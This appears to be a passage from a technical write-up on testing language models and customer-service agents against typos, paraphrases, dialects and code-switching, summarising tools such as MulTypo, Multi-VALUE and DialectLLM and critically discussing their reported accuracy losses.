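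MulTypo multiplies the number of words by the dose to get the number of errors, so a 25-word message at 20% gets five. It then adds them one at a time:

1. It draws a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A 12-letter word is thus twice as likely to be drawn as a three-letter word. Words that contain numbers, including written-out ones such as "three", are exempt.
2. It draws a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and later letters are more likely than earlier ones, because people rarely mistype the start of a word.
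3. It draws the kind of error. Replacements, deletions and transpositions each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertions have 15.25%. A replacement uses the key to the left or right in the same row. A transposition must involve both hands, so "lamp" can become "lmap" but not "lapm", because the right hand types both "m" and "p".
4. It halves the word's weight, so that the next error will probably fall elsewhere.

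A final check prevents one error from undoing another.

The researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and altered 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. The drop in performance depended strongly on the task. With 10% of words altered, the Qwen models' average in reading comprehension fell from just over 50 to about 45, but their ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another barely changed. In arithmetic, their average fell from about 40 with clean text to about 27 with 70% of words altered. With 10% altered, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its overall score and the smallest lost 9.9%, while the largest and smallest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

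The next table shows the relative change in score at a dose of 10%, averaged over tasks and over the models in each family.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | -5.6% | -3.0% |
| German | -1.5% | -4.0% | -6.4% |
| French | -2.8% | -3.3% | -6.3% |
| Greek | +0.2% | -6.5% | -5.1% |
| Russian | -11.9% | -4.7% | -15.8% |
| Arabic | -9.7% | -5.5% | -6.9% |
| Hindi | -9.4% | -10.0% | -8.6% |
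| Bengali | -10.6% | -17.5% | -5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and generally more robust in languages that use the Latin alphabet. The Gemma and OLMo results mostly fit this, but the Qwen models lost more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. The set of tasks also differed by language. Bengali, for example, lacks the sentence comparison task, on which typos did the least harm, so its average loss looks larger than it would on the same tasks as English. OLMo's small loss in Bengali doesn't show robustness, because its clean score was only 20.3.

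They also compared MulTypo with a program that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard layout. In most languages, people judged MulTypo's errors more natural. MulTypo's errors also lowered model scores much less. On arithmetic in four languages with 70% of the words altered, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8% with MulTypo's errors and 12.0% with the other program's. Zhao and colleagues think the models' training data probably included human-like typos. But real human misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history lowered the score to 16.4%. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the drop. MulTypo's errors may also be less harmful because it leaves first letters and numbers unchanged.

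### When software converts what the user types

Japanese users often type the sound of a word in Latin letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. To write 参加 ("participation"), they type "sanka". Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* that a single typing error can corrupt the whole word. If the user types "sanak", the editor may produce 三亜k, which is meaningless and shares no characters with 参加. The typing error has an edit distance of 1, but the text that the assistant receives is at an edit distance of 3 from the intended word.

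Their program imitates this by converting part of a question into Latin letters, swapping two letters or replacing one, and converting the result back. It also makes three errors that don't involve a wrong keystroke within the word. It can substitute a different word with the same sound, such as 酸化 ("oxidation"), which is also typed "sanka". It can convert an English word by mistake, so that "minecraft" becomes a jumble of Japanese and Latin characters. It can also write Latin letters and digits in the wide form that Japanese keyboards offer.

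In one study, researchers introduced five types of error into 384 multiple-choice questions, altering 10% of the eligible words or characters, and tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 60.9% on the clean questions, 56.2% with swapped letters and 54.2% with replaced letters. The loss was larger on questions about everyday knowledge, where accuracy fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swapped letters and 73.0% with replaced letters. The other three types of error barely changed average accuracy, which stayed between 60.5% and 61.0%.

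The average loss may be near zero because models can understand questions despite wrongly chosen words, or because many questions barely changed. In one question, the program turned "As of 2024" into "2024, original sin", and a model still picked the right game console. However, the program could choose a wrong word only where the question contained one from a prepared list of homophones, and it could garble or widen Latin text only where there was some. Many questions probably had few words or characters that it could change.

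Korean has a similar problem, although typing it involves no conversion step. Its script combines letters, called jamo, into blocks that each represent a syllable, so one wrong letter changes the whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such errors with deleted spaces in Korean exam questions. Wrong letters lowered accuracy more than deleted spaces did, including in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. A missing space was also the mildest error in HIVE, so in both languages models handle words run together better than misspelled ones.

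## Paraphrase and changes of register

A customer can spell every word correctly and still phrase a request in a way the tester never thought of. Testers imitate this by paraphrasing the simulated user's messages, but they use "paraphrase" for four different changes. The table shows each change applied to Nadia Brandt's message about the desk lamp.

| What changes | Message | Where the meaning becomes doubtful |
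|---|---|---|
| Words | Hello, this is Nadia Brandt. I'd like to send back the table lamp from purchase W5038416. The switch is faulty and no one has replied to my messages. | The store may sell both desk lamps and table lamps |
| Structure | Hi, this is Nadia Brandt. Nobody has answered my emails. The switch is broken on the desk lamp from order W5038416, and I want to return it. | "It" could mean the lamp or the whole order |
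| Register | Dear Sir or Madam, my name is Nadia Brandt. I was wondering whether it might be possible to return the desk lamp from order W5038416, as the switch is broken and my emails remain unanswered. | This could be a question about the store's policy |
| Directness | Hi, this is Nadia Brandt. I have the desk lamp from order W5038416. The switch is broken and nobody has answered my emails. | She might want a return, an exchange or a repair |

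Synonyms are risky where the store gives a word a fixed meaning. Replacing "broken" with "faulty" does no harm, but replacing "return" with "swap" asks for a different action. Changing the sentence structure is riskier when a request has conditions. For example, if a rewrite of Mei Davis's τ-bench request mentions saving money first, she may seem to want only the return or only the exchange, rather than both.

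A shop assistant would take the formal version as a request. An agent that replies "Yes, you can return it within 30 days" has answered the literal question but changed nothing in the database. The last version leaves out the request, so the agent has to guess what the user wants or ask. Chen and colleagues test email agents with both formal requests and hints of this kind.

Many paraphrases make several of these changes at once, so the tester can't tell which of them caused a failure.

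### How testers produce the variants

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a catalogue of 68 alterations, published with a free IBM Research program that applies them one at a time. Nine of the alterations use a language model to paraphrase the text. One has the model change the vocabulary but keep the structure, another has it do the reverse, and a third lets it rephrase freely. Others make the text simpler or wordier, add natural-looking typos, or switch to a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike register, but none of the nine turns a request into a hint.

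The catalogue also has a program that replaces words with synonyms without using a language model. It finds the synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and chooses them according to each word's sense in the sentence. With the same seed it always makes the same replacements, whereas a language model may write a different paraphrase each time.

Translating a message into another language and back produces a paraphrase without any instruction about style. Tran notes that a more distant language causes more drift, so testers can roughly control the amount by choosing the language. Japanese, for example, often leaves out possessives and doesn't mark most plurals, so "my emails" might come back as "the email". This wouldn't matter in a message about a single lamp, but "return the lamps" could become "return the lamp".

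In a persona paraphrase, the model rewrites the message in the voice of a plausible person. This changes vocabulary, length and register together, and the model may invent details to fit the character. If it has a retired teacher mention that she needs the lamp for reading, a helpful agent might offer a replacement instead of a refund.

A model asked for several paraphrases tends to repeat itself. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, therefore had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write ten rewrites of each question for each kind of change and kept five that were not duplicates. This removes identical texts but can keep two rewrites that differ by only one word. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also adds variety but probably adds mistakes.

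The model also mixed the kinds of change, which makes comparisons between kinds of paraphrase less reliable. When it was supposed to alter only the structure of "Write a function to find the n'th lucas number", it also replaced "write" with "create" and "find" with "calculates". Another structural rewrite turned a question about the pain of a sore throat into one about the pain of "a sore".

Tran checked the catalogue with a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, which compared 313 altered texts with their originals. On average it found the same meaning in 67% of the alterations meant to preserve it, and in 15% of those meant to change the content. The 313 texts came from only six originals, and Tran presents the check as a demonstration, not a ranking of the alterations. The judge also wrongly accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

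### Small losses and some gains on single questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to reword questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways: new words, new structure and free paraphrase. In the table, the first column of numbers shows how far the worst of the three fell below the score on the original questions, and the second shows the gap between the best and worst versions. The last column shows the loss from the worst word-level change, such as typos, split words or extra spaces. All figures are percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

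| Model | Loss with the worst paraphrase | Spread | Loss with the worst word-level change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

For seven of the eight models, even the worst paraphrase lowered the score by about a point or less. Typical losses are probably smaller, because the lowest of three scores partly reflects chance. GPT-5 lost more, and the cause is unclear. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. The comparison with word-level changes isn't quite fair, because their typo program by default gives each word a 50% chance of an error, a far higher rate than most people's.

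On average, neither of the two Llama 3.1 models did worse with any kind of paraphrase, and the smaller one scored about three points higher with the kind that helped it most. Tran warns in the catalogue that free paraphrase can raise accuracy as well as lower it, so the result doesn't measure only how sensitive a model is to wording.

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small losses. Models may cope well with rewording, or GPT-4o may make the questions easier, either because it standardises the language or because models do better with text that a model wrote. The second explanation matters for simulated users because their messages are already tidier than most people's, and a paraphrase by another model is likely to be just as tidy.

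Paraphrases written by people would help decide between the two. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Sun, Shaib and Wallace gave models task instructions that people had reworded and found consistent losses. The study tested older models, and it reworded task instructions rather than customer requests. Still, its result is a reason not to treat the near-zero losses in the table as proof that real users' wording does no harm.

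### Why the spread matters

A benchmark usually contains only one of the many ways users might word each question. Suppose two models both score 50%. The first answers the same half of the questions correctly however they are worded. The second answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. A test with one wording per question can't distinguish them, but only users of the second model can get a correct answer by rephrasing a question it got wrong.

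Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the variance of the results. They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, for every question in every altered version. Then

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If a model answers a proportion p of a question's versions correctly, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). This is 0 if the result never changes and at most 0.25, when the model answers half of the versions correctly. The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance, so it is 0 for the first model above and 1 for the second.

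In most of the open models, about half of the variance lay within questions. In Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it was more than a quarter. These shares cover every alteration in the benchmark, not only paraphrase. Padding a question with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points in the worst case, so padding probably accounts for much of that model's share. The researchers call the within-question part an upper bound because they ran each version only once, so random variation between runs counts as sensitivity to wording.

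The same limits apply to their finding that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding changed the rankings most. A ranking can also change just because two models with nearly equal scores swap places. Still, a lead of one or two points on one set of wordings is weak evidence that a model is better.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. When Tran's program replaced words with ones that people often confuse, such as "their" for "there", accuracy on a set of science questions barely changed, yet about fifty answers changed in each model tested. A tester with five paraphrases per task should therefore report both the mean and the share of tasks in which the agent succeeds on all five. That share would show how reliably the agent handles different wordings, much as pass^k does for repeated runs.

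In some products, a router first selects which of several models will answer, which adds another source of variation in the answers. Huot and colleagues tested a router that uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to select among 11 models. It sent a paraphrased question to the same model as the original only 58.9% of the time. But a typo changed the selection almost as often as a full rewrite did, so some of the switching may be due to randomness in the router.

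### Reworded customers in τ-bench

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested paraphrase in whole conversations. One of their tests uses the airline tasks of τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so their main results use the remaining 26. A public dashboard at Princeton, where they work, shows their results.

GPT-4o writes five reworded versions of the simulated user's scenario, such as a request to book a flight to Seattle. The simulator is also instructed to keep the same style in later messages. The protocol describes no change to the agent's policy in this test. According to one sentence in the paper's appendix, the agent receives the task instruction, but in τ-bench's design only the simulated user sees it.

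The agent therefore reads a message that the simulator has composed from a reworded scenario, and the tester doesn't control the message's exact wording. The test also doesn't isolate paraphrase, because by default the researchers use a level they call naturalistic, which adds typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments and inconsistent capital letters. A lower score could come from any of these.

Rewriting a scenario can also remove information. In an example of a stronger level, the original customer has three checked bags, but one rewrite mentions only three bags "with me" and doesn't say that she wants to check them. A simulated user working from this version might tell the agent that they are hand luggage, and the agent would then make the wrong booking because of the rewrite. GPT-4o is instructed to preserve all information, but the protocol doesn't check whether it does. The only filter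 removes leftover formatting and discards rewrites shorter than ten characters.

The researchers divide the accuracy with reworded scenarios by the accuracy with the original ones and cap the result at 1:

prompt robustness = min(reworded accuracy / original accuracy, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% gets a ratio of 0.90, and one that falls from 40% to 32% gets 0.80, although both lose eight points.

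In the 13-agent table on Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the ratios run from 0.74 to 1.00. Accuracy with the original scenarios runs from 32.1% to 83.1% and is a poor predictor of steadiness, since its correlation with the ratio is only 0.09. The most accurate agent has a ratio of 0.93, while the least accurate has a perfect 1.00. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* covers all 50 original tasks, and there the ratios run from 0.77 to 1.00 and the correlation is about 0.19.

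Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model whose results are in Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, has the lowest ratio on the 26 tasks. Its accuracy was 42.3%, and its ratio of 0.737 implies about 31% with reworded scenarios. The weak positive correlation between accuracy and steadiness depends on this one agent, and without it the correlation becomes slightly negative, at about -0.25.

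A second edition of the dashboard covers 15 agents, and it shows that an agent with a perfect ratio can still fail most of its attempts, however the customer phrases the request. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* both give a ratio of 1.000, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of its attempts and Claude 3 Haiku in 20.5%. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a lower ratio, 0.872, and an accuracy of 60.3%.

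Small differences between these ratios mean little because each of the 26 tasks accounts for 3.8 percentage points of accuracy. For an agent at 80% accuracy, failing one more task in every run lowers the ratio by about 0.05. Claude 3.5 Haiku's whole loss amounts to about three tasks.

The cap also biases the ratio downwards. Suppose rewording has no effect on an agent with 60% accuracy, but chance moves the second measurement to 54% or 66%. A result of 54% gives a ratio of 0.90, and 66% would give 1.10, which the cap reduces to 1.00. The average is then 0.95 instead of 1.00. The paired difference has no cap, so it would avoid this bias.

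Rabanser and colleagues found larger losses in several models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. They suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage in the airline task because the agent has few valid actions to choose from, while a web search that starts from a misreading can go further astray with each step. The simulated airline customer may also help by correcting misunderstandings, but an agent working on GAIA has nobody to ask.

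## Rewriting messages into a dialect

A customer who types "swtich" would correct it if she noticed, but Nadia Brandt's message in African American English, "The switch broken and ain't nobody answered my emails", has no errors to correct. The linguist William Labov showed in 1969 that speakers of the dialect can drop "is" only where standard English could shorten it to "'s". They can drop it from "the switch is broken" but not from "I know what it is". A program that deleted "is" at random would produce sentences that no speaker of the dialect uses.

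Some dialect features also carry information. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives "He been ate" as the equivalent of "He ate a long time ago". If Brandt wrote "I been sent the lamp back", she would be telling the agent that she returned it long ago, so her refund is probably overdue. An agent that took "been" for a typing error would miss this.

Dialect also matters to testers because any loss of accuracy it causes falls on the same people each time. Everyone mistypes now and then, but a customer who writes in a dialect may do so in every message.

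### Rules that depend on grammar

VALUE is a program that turns standard American English into African American English, using rules for 11 features that linguists have described. A parser first labels each word's part of speech and identifies how the words are related, such as which noun is the object of a verb. The program then applies each rule only where its conditions hold. The double negative rule requires an indefinite object, so "I don't have a receipt" becomes "I don't have no receipt", but "I don't have the receipt" stays as it is.

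*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 features and 50 dialects. The features come from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, in which linguists record how common each of 235 grammatical features is in each variety. Some of the features it leaves out need information that the text doesn't contain. For example, some varieties have different pronouns for groups of two, three, and four or more people, but a standard English "we" doesn't show how many people it includes.

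The table takes the last sentence of Brandt's clean message through three rules of this kind.

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (Clean sentence) | | The switch is broken and nobody has answered my emails. |
| Drop "is" | "Is" links a subject to its description | The switch broken and nobody has answered my emails. |
| Negate the auxiliary verb and put it first | The clause has a negative, indefinite subject ("nobody") and an auxiliary ("has") | The switch broken and hasn't nobody answered my emails. |
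| Use "ain't" | The clause has a negated auxiliary | The switch broken and ain't nobody answered my emails. |

The rules leave "I want to return the desk lamp" unchanged. One rule turns "she wants" into "she want", but "I want" has no "-s" to drop. The order of the rules can matter. If a rule for dropping auxiliaries had removed "has" first, the second rule in the table would have had no auxiliary to move.

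Other rules rebuild the whole sentence. In one Singapore English passive, "give" follows the subject and introduces whoever did the action, and the bare verb comes last. The program turns "The lamp was damaged by the courier" into "The lamp give the courier damage". A reader who doesn't know the construction might think the lamp did something to the courier.

To check VALUE's rules, three speakers of African American English judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. Depending on the rule, at least two of the three accepted 91 to 98% of the edits, but all three accepted only 58 to 85%. Much of the disagreement was about what people in their community would say, not about grammar. The speakers found constructions with the word "ass" sensitive. These are a regular part of the dialect's grammar, but outsiders often take them for swearing. VALUE left them out of the check, but the rule that produces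 them still changed 30% of the examples in one of the rewritten tests.

VALUE also replaces words, using 1,988 word pairs, such as "brother" and "homeboy", derived from tweets. These replacements changed 69% of the examples in the same test, so a drop in accuracy there may not come from grammar.

For Multi-VALUE, 72 speakers of ten dialects judged sentences in their own dialect. For each of the 92 rules covered, the majority accepted more than 81% of the edits. Speakers accepted whole questions less often because many contain several edits. They accepted 82.7% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, which has more features. This is roughly what one would expect if errors accumulate. If each edit had a 95% chance of being right, a question with eight independent edits would be entirely right 66% of the time.

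The ten dialects didn't include Singapore English, and only one speaker represented urban African American English. Speakers of other dialects approved many of the same rules, but they can't judge whether the rules together sound like Singapore English.

### How often to apply a feature

Feature density is how often a transformation applies a dialect feature, as a share of the places where it could. In "The switch is broken, the shade is loose and the box is damaged", a speaker could drop "is" three times, so a program that drops it once has a feature density of one third.

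Multi-VALUE uses the atlas's ratings to set how often it applies each dialect feature. A feature that is obligatory in a dialect gets a probability of 100%, one that is neither pervasive nor rare gets 60%, and a rare one gets 30%. These conversions are rough, and 30% is high for a feature that linguists call rare. Pan and colleagues point out that the program gives uncommon features extra weight because it was designed for stress tests. Real speakers may also use fewer dialect features with a shop's customer service than with a friend.

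Too much dialect can exaggerate the drop in a model's score. On reading-comprehension questions, RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 81.8 out of 100 in standard English and 76.1 in Multi-VALUE's Indian English. It scored 77.7 when Indian English speakers had corrected or removed the faulty edits, so more than a quarter of the apparent loss came from text that the speakers wouldn't have written. Testers can run the same tasks at several densities of dialect, which would at least show whether an agent fails only on extreme text.

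### Having a language model write the dialect

The simplest method is to ask a model to rewrite a message in a dialect such as Irish English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models readily change vocabulary and spelling but tend to keep standard grammar, even when the prompt asks for nonstandard grammar. The models also mixed up countries. For Australian English they changed "eggplant" to "aubergine", although Australians say "eggplant", and they often gave Philippine texts British spellings, although Philippine English uses American spellings.

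*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model one feature from the atlas at a time, with written instructions. One feature, for example, is calling objects "she". The model first checks whether the sentence contains a pronoun that refers to an inanimate object. If it does, the model changes the pronoun. Otherwise, it skips the feature. A second model then compares the sentence before and after, and the program keeps the edit only if the meaning is the same. The features come in random order, and each test question ends up with about two of them on average.

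The instructions can introduce errors, because a model wrote them too. Oh and colleagues traced some bad rewrites to a worked example that was supposed to change only the tense but also dropped "yesterday", turning "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum". Models that followed the example began to drop other time expressions. If a customer's "I bought the lamp on Monday" became "I have bought the lamp", the agent could not tell whether the return was in time.

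DialectLLM changes vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. It covers nine national varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 first search the web for words and spellings that differ from American ones. Linguists and native speakers then rate these differences, and the atlas's grammatical features, on a scale from absent to obligatory. Finally, a model changes the words and spellings in a conversation, applies the grammatical features one by one, and checks the changed words against the ratings. For example, "linen closet" becomes "hot press" in Irish English.

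The new ratings agreed with the atlas on only 34% of the grammatical features. The atlas describes speech, some of it old-fashioned, so a low figure isn't surprising, but the new ratings are also uncertain. American, Australian, British and Canadian English each had only one rater, a linguist. For the other varieties, three people rated each feature, and in 82% of cases all three agreed on whether it exists.

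Oh and colleagues also asked whether an assistant should use each feature in its own replies. Everyone they asked said that people often use "like" as a filler ("I am, like, really tired") and that an assistant shouldn't. In some varieties, as many as 90% of the atlas's features were judged unsuitable for assistants. The researchers then made two versions of each conversation, a full version with all the features that users write and a restricted version with only those suitable for assistants. Native speakers of six varieties preferred the restricted version of the assistant's reply in 81% of pairs and the full version in 4%. The preference was weakest among speakers of Indian English, who chose the restricted version in 53% of pairs and often saw no clear difference.

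A program that rewrites a whole stored conversation into dialect also rewrites the assistant's turns, which changes the context that the assistant works from. A tester who wants to measure the effect of a customer's dialect should rewrite only the customer's messages.

In another comparison, native speakers preferred DialectLLM's conversations to Trans-EnV's in about 99% of pairs. This comparison covered only one earlier method, and the material favoured DialectLLM. The researchers had built the conversations around words that differ between countries, and Trans-EnV doesn't change vocabulary in dialects, though the speakers also complained about its awkward grammar. They had to choose the less bad version if both were bad, so the result doesn't show how close DialectLLM comes to real speech.

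An example from their paper shows how three programs render the same advice to a traveller in Australian English.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | Look for places with full parking lots |
| Multi-VALUE | Look places full parking lots |
| Trans-EnV | Look for places with full parking lots, and avoid places with empty lots |
| DialectLLM | Look for places with chockers car parks |

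Multi-VALUE dropped two prepositions. Trans-EnV added a piece of advice, which its meaning check should have caught. DialectLLM used "chockers", slang for "full", even in the version for assistants, because it separated only the grammatical features into those for users and those for assistants. Slang in an otherwise neutral reply can look like a caricature as easily as odd grammar can.

### Choosing a method

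| Method | Control | Coverage | Repeatability | Source of stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-VALUE | Single rules and their density | Grammar of 50 dialects | Exact with a fixed random seed | Too many features in one message |
| Plain prompting | Very little | Any dialect the model has seen | Varies between runs | The model's own idea of the speakers |
| Trans-EnV | Choice of features, but a model decides where they fit | Grammar of 18 dialects, plus learner English | Varies between runs | Outdated features, faulty instructions |
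| DialectLLM | Probability of each feature, but a model may skip it | Words, spelling and grammar of nine national varieties | Varies between runs | Slang, and one variety per country |

Rules are the best choice for finding out which dialect feature an agent can't handle, because a tester can switch on one feature at a time. They can also run on every message a simulated user writes during a live conversation. But the rules in Multi-VALUE don't change vocabulary or spelling, so an "Irish" customer would still write "color".

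DialectLLM is probably a better source of plausible customer messages, but it has no African American or Singapore English. The program selects dialect features once per conversation, so a feature with a probability of 60% is available throughout six conversations in ten and absent from the other four. This gives some variety among customers, whereas a rule-based test at a density of 60% would make them all alike, each using the feature about three times in five.

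If a method relies on a model, testers should store the rewritten text so that every agent gets the same words, and have a speaker of the dialect read a sample.

### How much accuracy models lose

Some of the largest losses come from older models trained only on standard English. When Ziems and colleagues tested BERT on answering questions about a text, its score fell from 77.2 to 61.5 in Multi-VALUE's Singapore English and to 71.2 in its African American English. In another of their tests, which is closer to tool use, T5-3b turned questions into database queries. The share of queries that returned the right result fell from 75.6% to 64.9% in Singapore English and 66.9% in African American English. Both models are far weaker than current assistants.

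Lee and colleagues tested seven newer models on six sets of questions. The largest loss was 12.5% in a dialect and 46.3% in learner English, which isn't a dialect. To imitate learners, the researchers replaced difficult words and added features that a grammar checker had found in learners' essays. In one maths problem, "twice as many cars as Robert" became "twice many car Robert". A model that fails on this may have trouble with missing words, so its failure is weak evidence of how it handles a community's grammar.

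Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE at its default densities to rewrite questions from BoolQ, MMLU and SciQ (science exam questions), leaving the answers and supporting texts in standard English. In each cell of the table, the first number is the change in percentage points over all altered questions. The second, in brackets, is the inflated figure for only the questions the model had answered correctly in standard English.

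| Test and dialect | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, African American English | -3.6 (-14.1) | -2.8 (-8.1) | -1.9 (-5.0) |
| BoolQ, Singapore English | -4.8 (-16.7) | -5.6 (-11.8) | -3.1 (-7.7) |
| SciQ, African American English | -1.0 (-1.8) | -0.5 (-0.9) | -0.7 (-1.2) |
| SciQ, Singapore English | -2.6 (-3.6) | -1.9 (-2.0) | -1.6 (-2.6) |
| MMLU, African American English | +0.1 (-15.6) | -1.8 (-7.7) | -2.3 (-7.7) |
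| MMLU, Singapore English | 0.0 (-21.6) | -2.8 (-10.1) | -2.8 (-11.2) |

The reduction of up to 20% in the paper's summary is a figure of the second kind. Across all altered questions, no model lost more than 5.6 points in either dialect, and losses on SciQ were mostly below two points. Tests with the human-written questions of ReDial suggest that real messages could still cause larger losses.

The figures for Chicano English are less reliable. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini lost 6.1 points over all altered questions but only 4.8 among those it had answered correctly in standard English. If both figures were based on the same questions, the overall loss couldn't be the larger one, because questions the model had got wrong could only reduce it. The mismatch probably arises because the Chicano English score covers the 6,772 questions that the rules changed, while the standard English score covers 11,672.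 The altered questions may have been harder to begin with. For the two dialects in the table, the sets of questions overlap by at least 95%, so this problem hardly affects them.

Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time. Dropping "the" rarely did harm, but moving a prepositional phrase to the front of the sentence lowered accuracy in all three models. Three other rules had large effects: replacing "there" with "it" (as in "It's some milk in the fridge"), dropping "is" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". Where one of these could apply, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss caused by the dialect's full set of rules, and for 64 to 85% in the American dialects.

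These shares count only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, so they include answers that almost any small edit would have changed. Adding "y'all" seems unlikely to make a question much harder. A control with an equally small edit in standard English, such as changing "There is" to "There's", would show how much of the loss is due to dialect.

### Six regions of Vietnam

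Rewrites by people avoid some of the problems of generated dialect. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six regions rewrite 400 Vietnamese test items, which gave 2,400 dialect versions. The items cover recognising emotions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a text, and answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters lost an average of 2.8 points on the dialect versions.

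That average hides large differences between regions. The table also shows the perplexity of the rewritten text, which measures how poorly a small language model predicted it. A ratio of 2 means the dialect text had twice the perplexity of the standard version.

| Region | Perplexity ratio | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | +0.4 |
| South | 1.49 | -1.8 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | -2.2 |
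| South-Central | 1.90 | -2.4 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | -4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | -6.2 |

Standard written Vietnamese is close to the northern dialect, which would explain why northern rewrites did no harm. Across the six regions, the perplexity ratio closely predicts the loss (the correlation between the two columns is -0.99). But it doesn't predict which tasks lose the most points. Sentence comparison had a ratio of 2.2 and lost 1.5 points on average, while question answering had a ratio of 2.4 and lost 5.2.

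For the question-answering task, the annotators rewrote the question in dialect but left the text that contains the answer in the standard language. A customer service assistant can face the same mismatch when a customer writes in dialect and the store's policy is in the standard language. Tran and colleagues suggest that models have trouble matching a dialect question to a standard-language text. Scores on this task fell by an average of 9.8 points for the dialects from Quang Binh to Hue.

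GPT-4o lost only about one point on average and 1.9 in the most difficult region, while Qwen2.5-3B lost 10.4 there. With 100 items per task, a difference of one or two points in a single model could easily be chance. Reviewers found that 6.5% of the rewrites did not keep their original meaning and another 21.4% kept it only in part. If the researchers didn't repair all of these before the test, some of the measured loss comes from changed questions rather than dialect.

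### Does a model have to recognise the dialect?

Oh and colleagues also asked 17 models to identify which of the nine national varieties a conversation was in. Even the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.1 (since superseded), were right only about 70% of the time. Canadian English was the hardest to identify. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly in 33% of cases and labelled it American in 31%, while Qwen3-235B labelled it American in 69%. Some of these conversations were short and had few clues, although the test accepted several answers when every change fitted more than one country.

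Oh and colleagues describe misidentifying a dialect as an early failure that can lead to errors in answering questions and reasoning. Their example is a British customer who asks a shopping agent for red pants in medium and receives trousers, although "pants" means underwear in Britain. Knowing the dialect would clearly help here, but they didn't measure whether models do worse on a task when they misidentify the dialect, so their claim remains a hypothesis.

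Training Qwen3-8B to identify dialects made it much better at that task but worse at choosing a reply in the right dialect, by 10.6 points on average. Recognising a dialect is therefore not enough for responding in it. The result isn't conclusive, because the training may have taught the model to look for a few telltale words, and choosing a suitably phrased reply isn't the same as understanding a request.

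Canadian English is also a weak example for the claim, because it is so close to American English that a model that confuses the two will rarely misinterpret what a customer wants, even though models recognise Canadian English poorly. A model could also correctly identify "The lamp give the courier damage" as coming from Singapore and still misinterpret who damaged what.

Comparing models wouldn't help much either, because larger models tend to be better at both recognising dialects and solving tasks. A more direct test would be to give one agent the same dialect messages three times: without a label, with the correct name of the dialect, and with a wrong one. If misidentification causes the failures, the correct label should prevent some of them and the wrong label should cause more. The label would probably matter for "pants" but make little difference for a missing "is".

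## Messages that mix two languages

A customer who speaks two languages may use both with the same assistant, which linguists call code-switching. The switch can come between messages, between sentences or within a sentence. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) recorded code-switching in chats between a chatbot and 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole. One student, writing in the creole Papiamentu, hoped to work some day "komo kabes di skol òf den beleid/onderwijs inspectie" (as a school head or in policy or education inspection).

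| Word | komo | kabes | di | skol | òf | den | beleid | onderwijs | inspectie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
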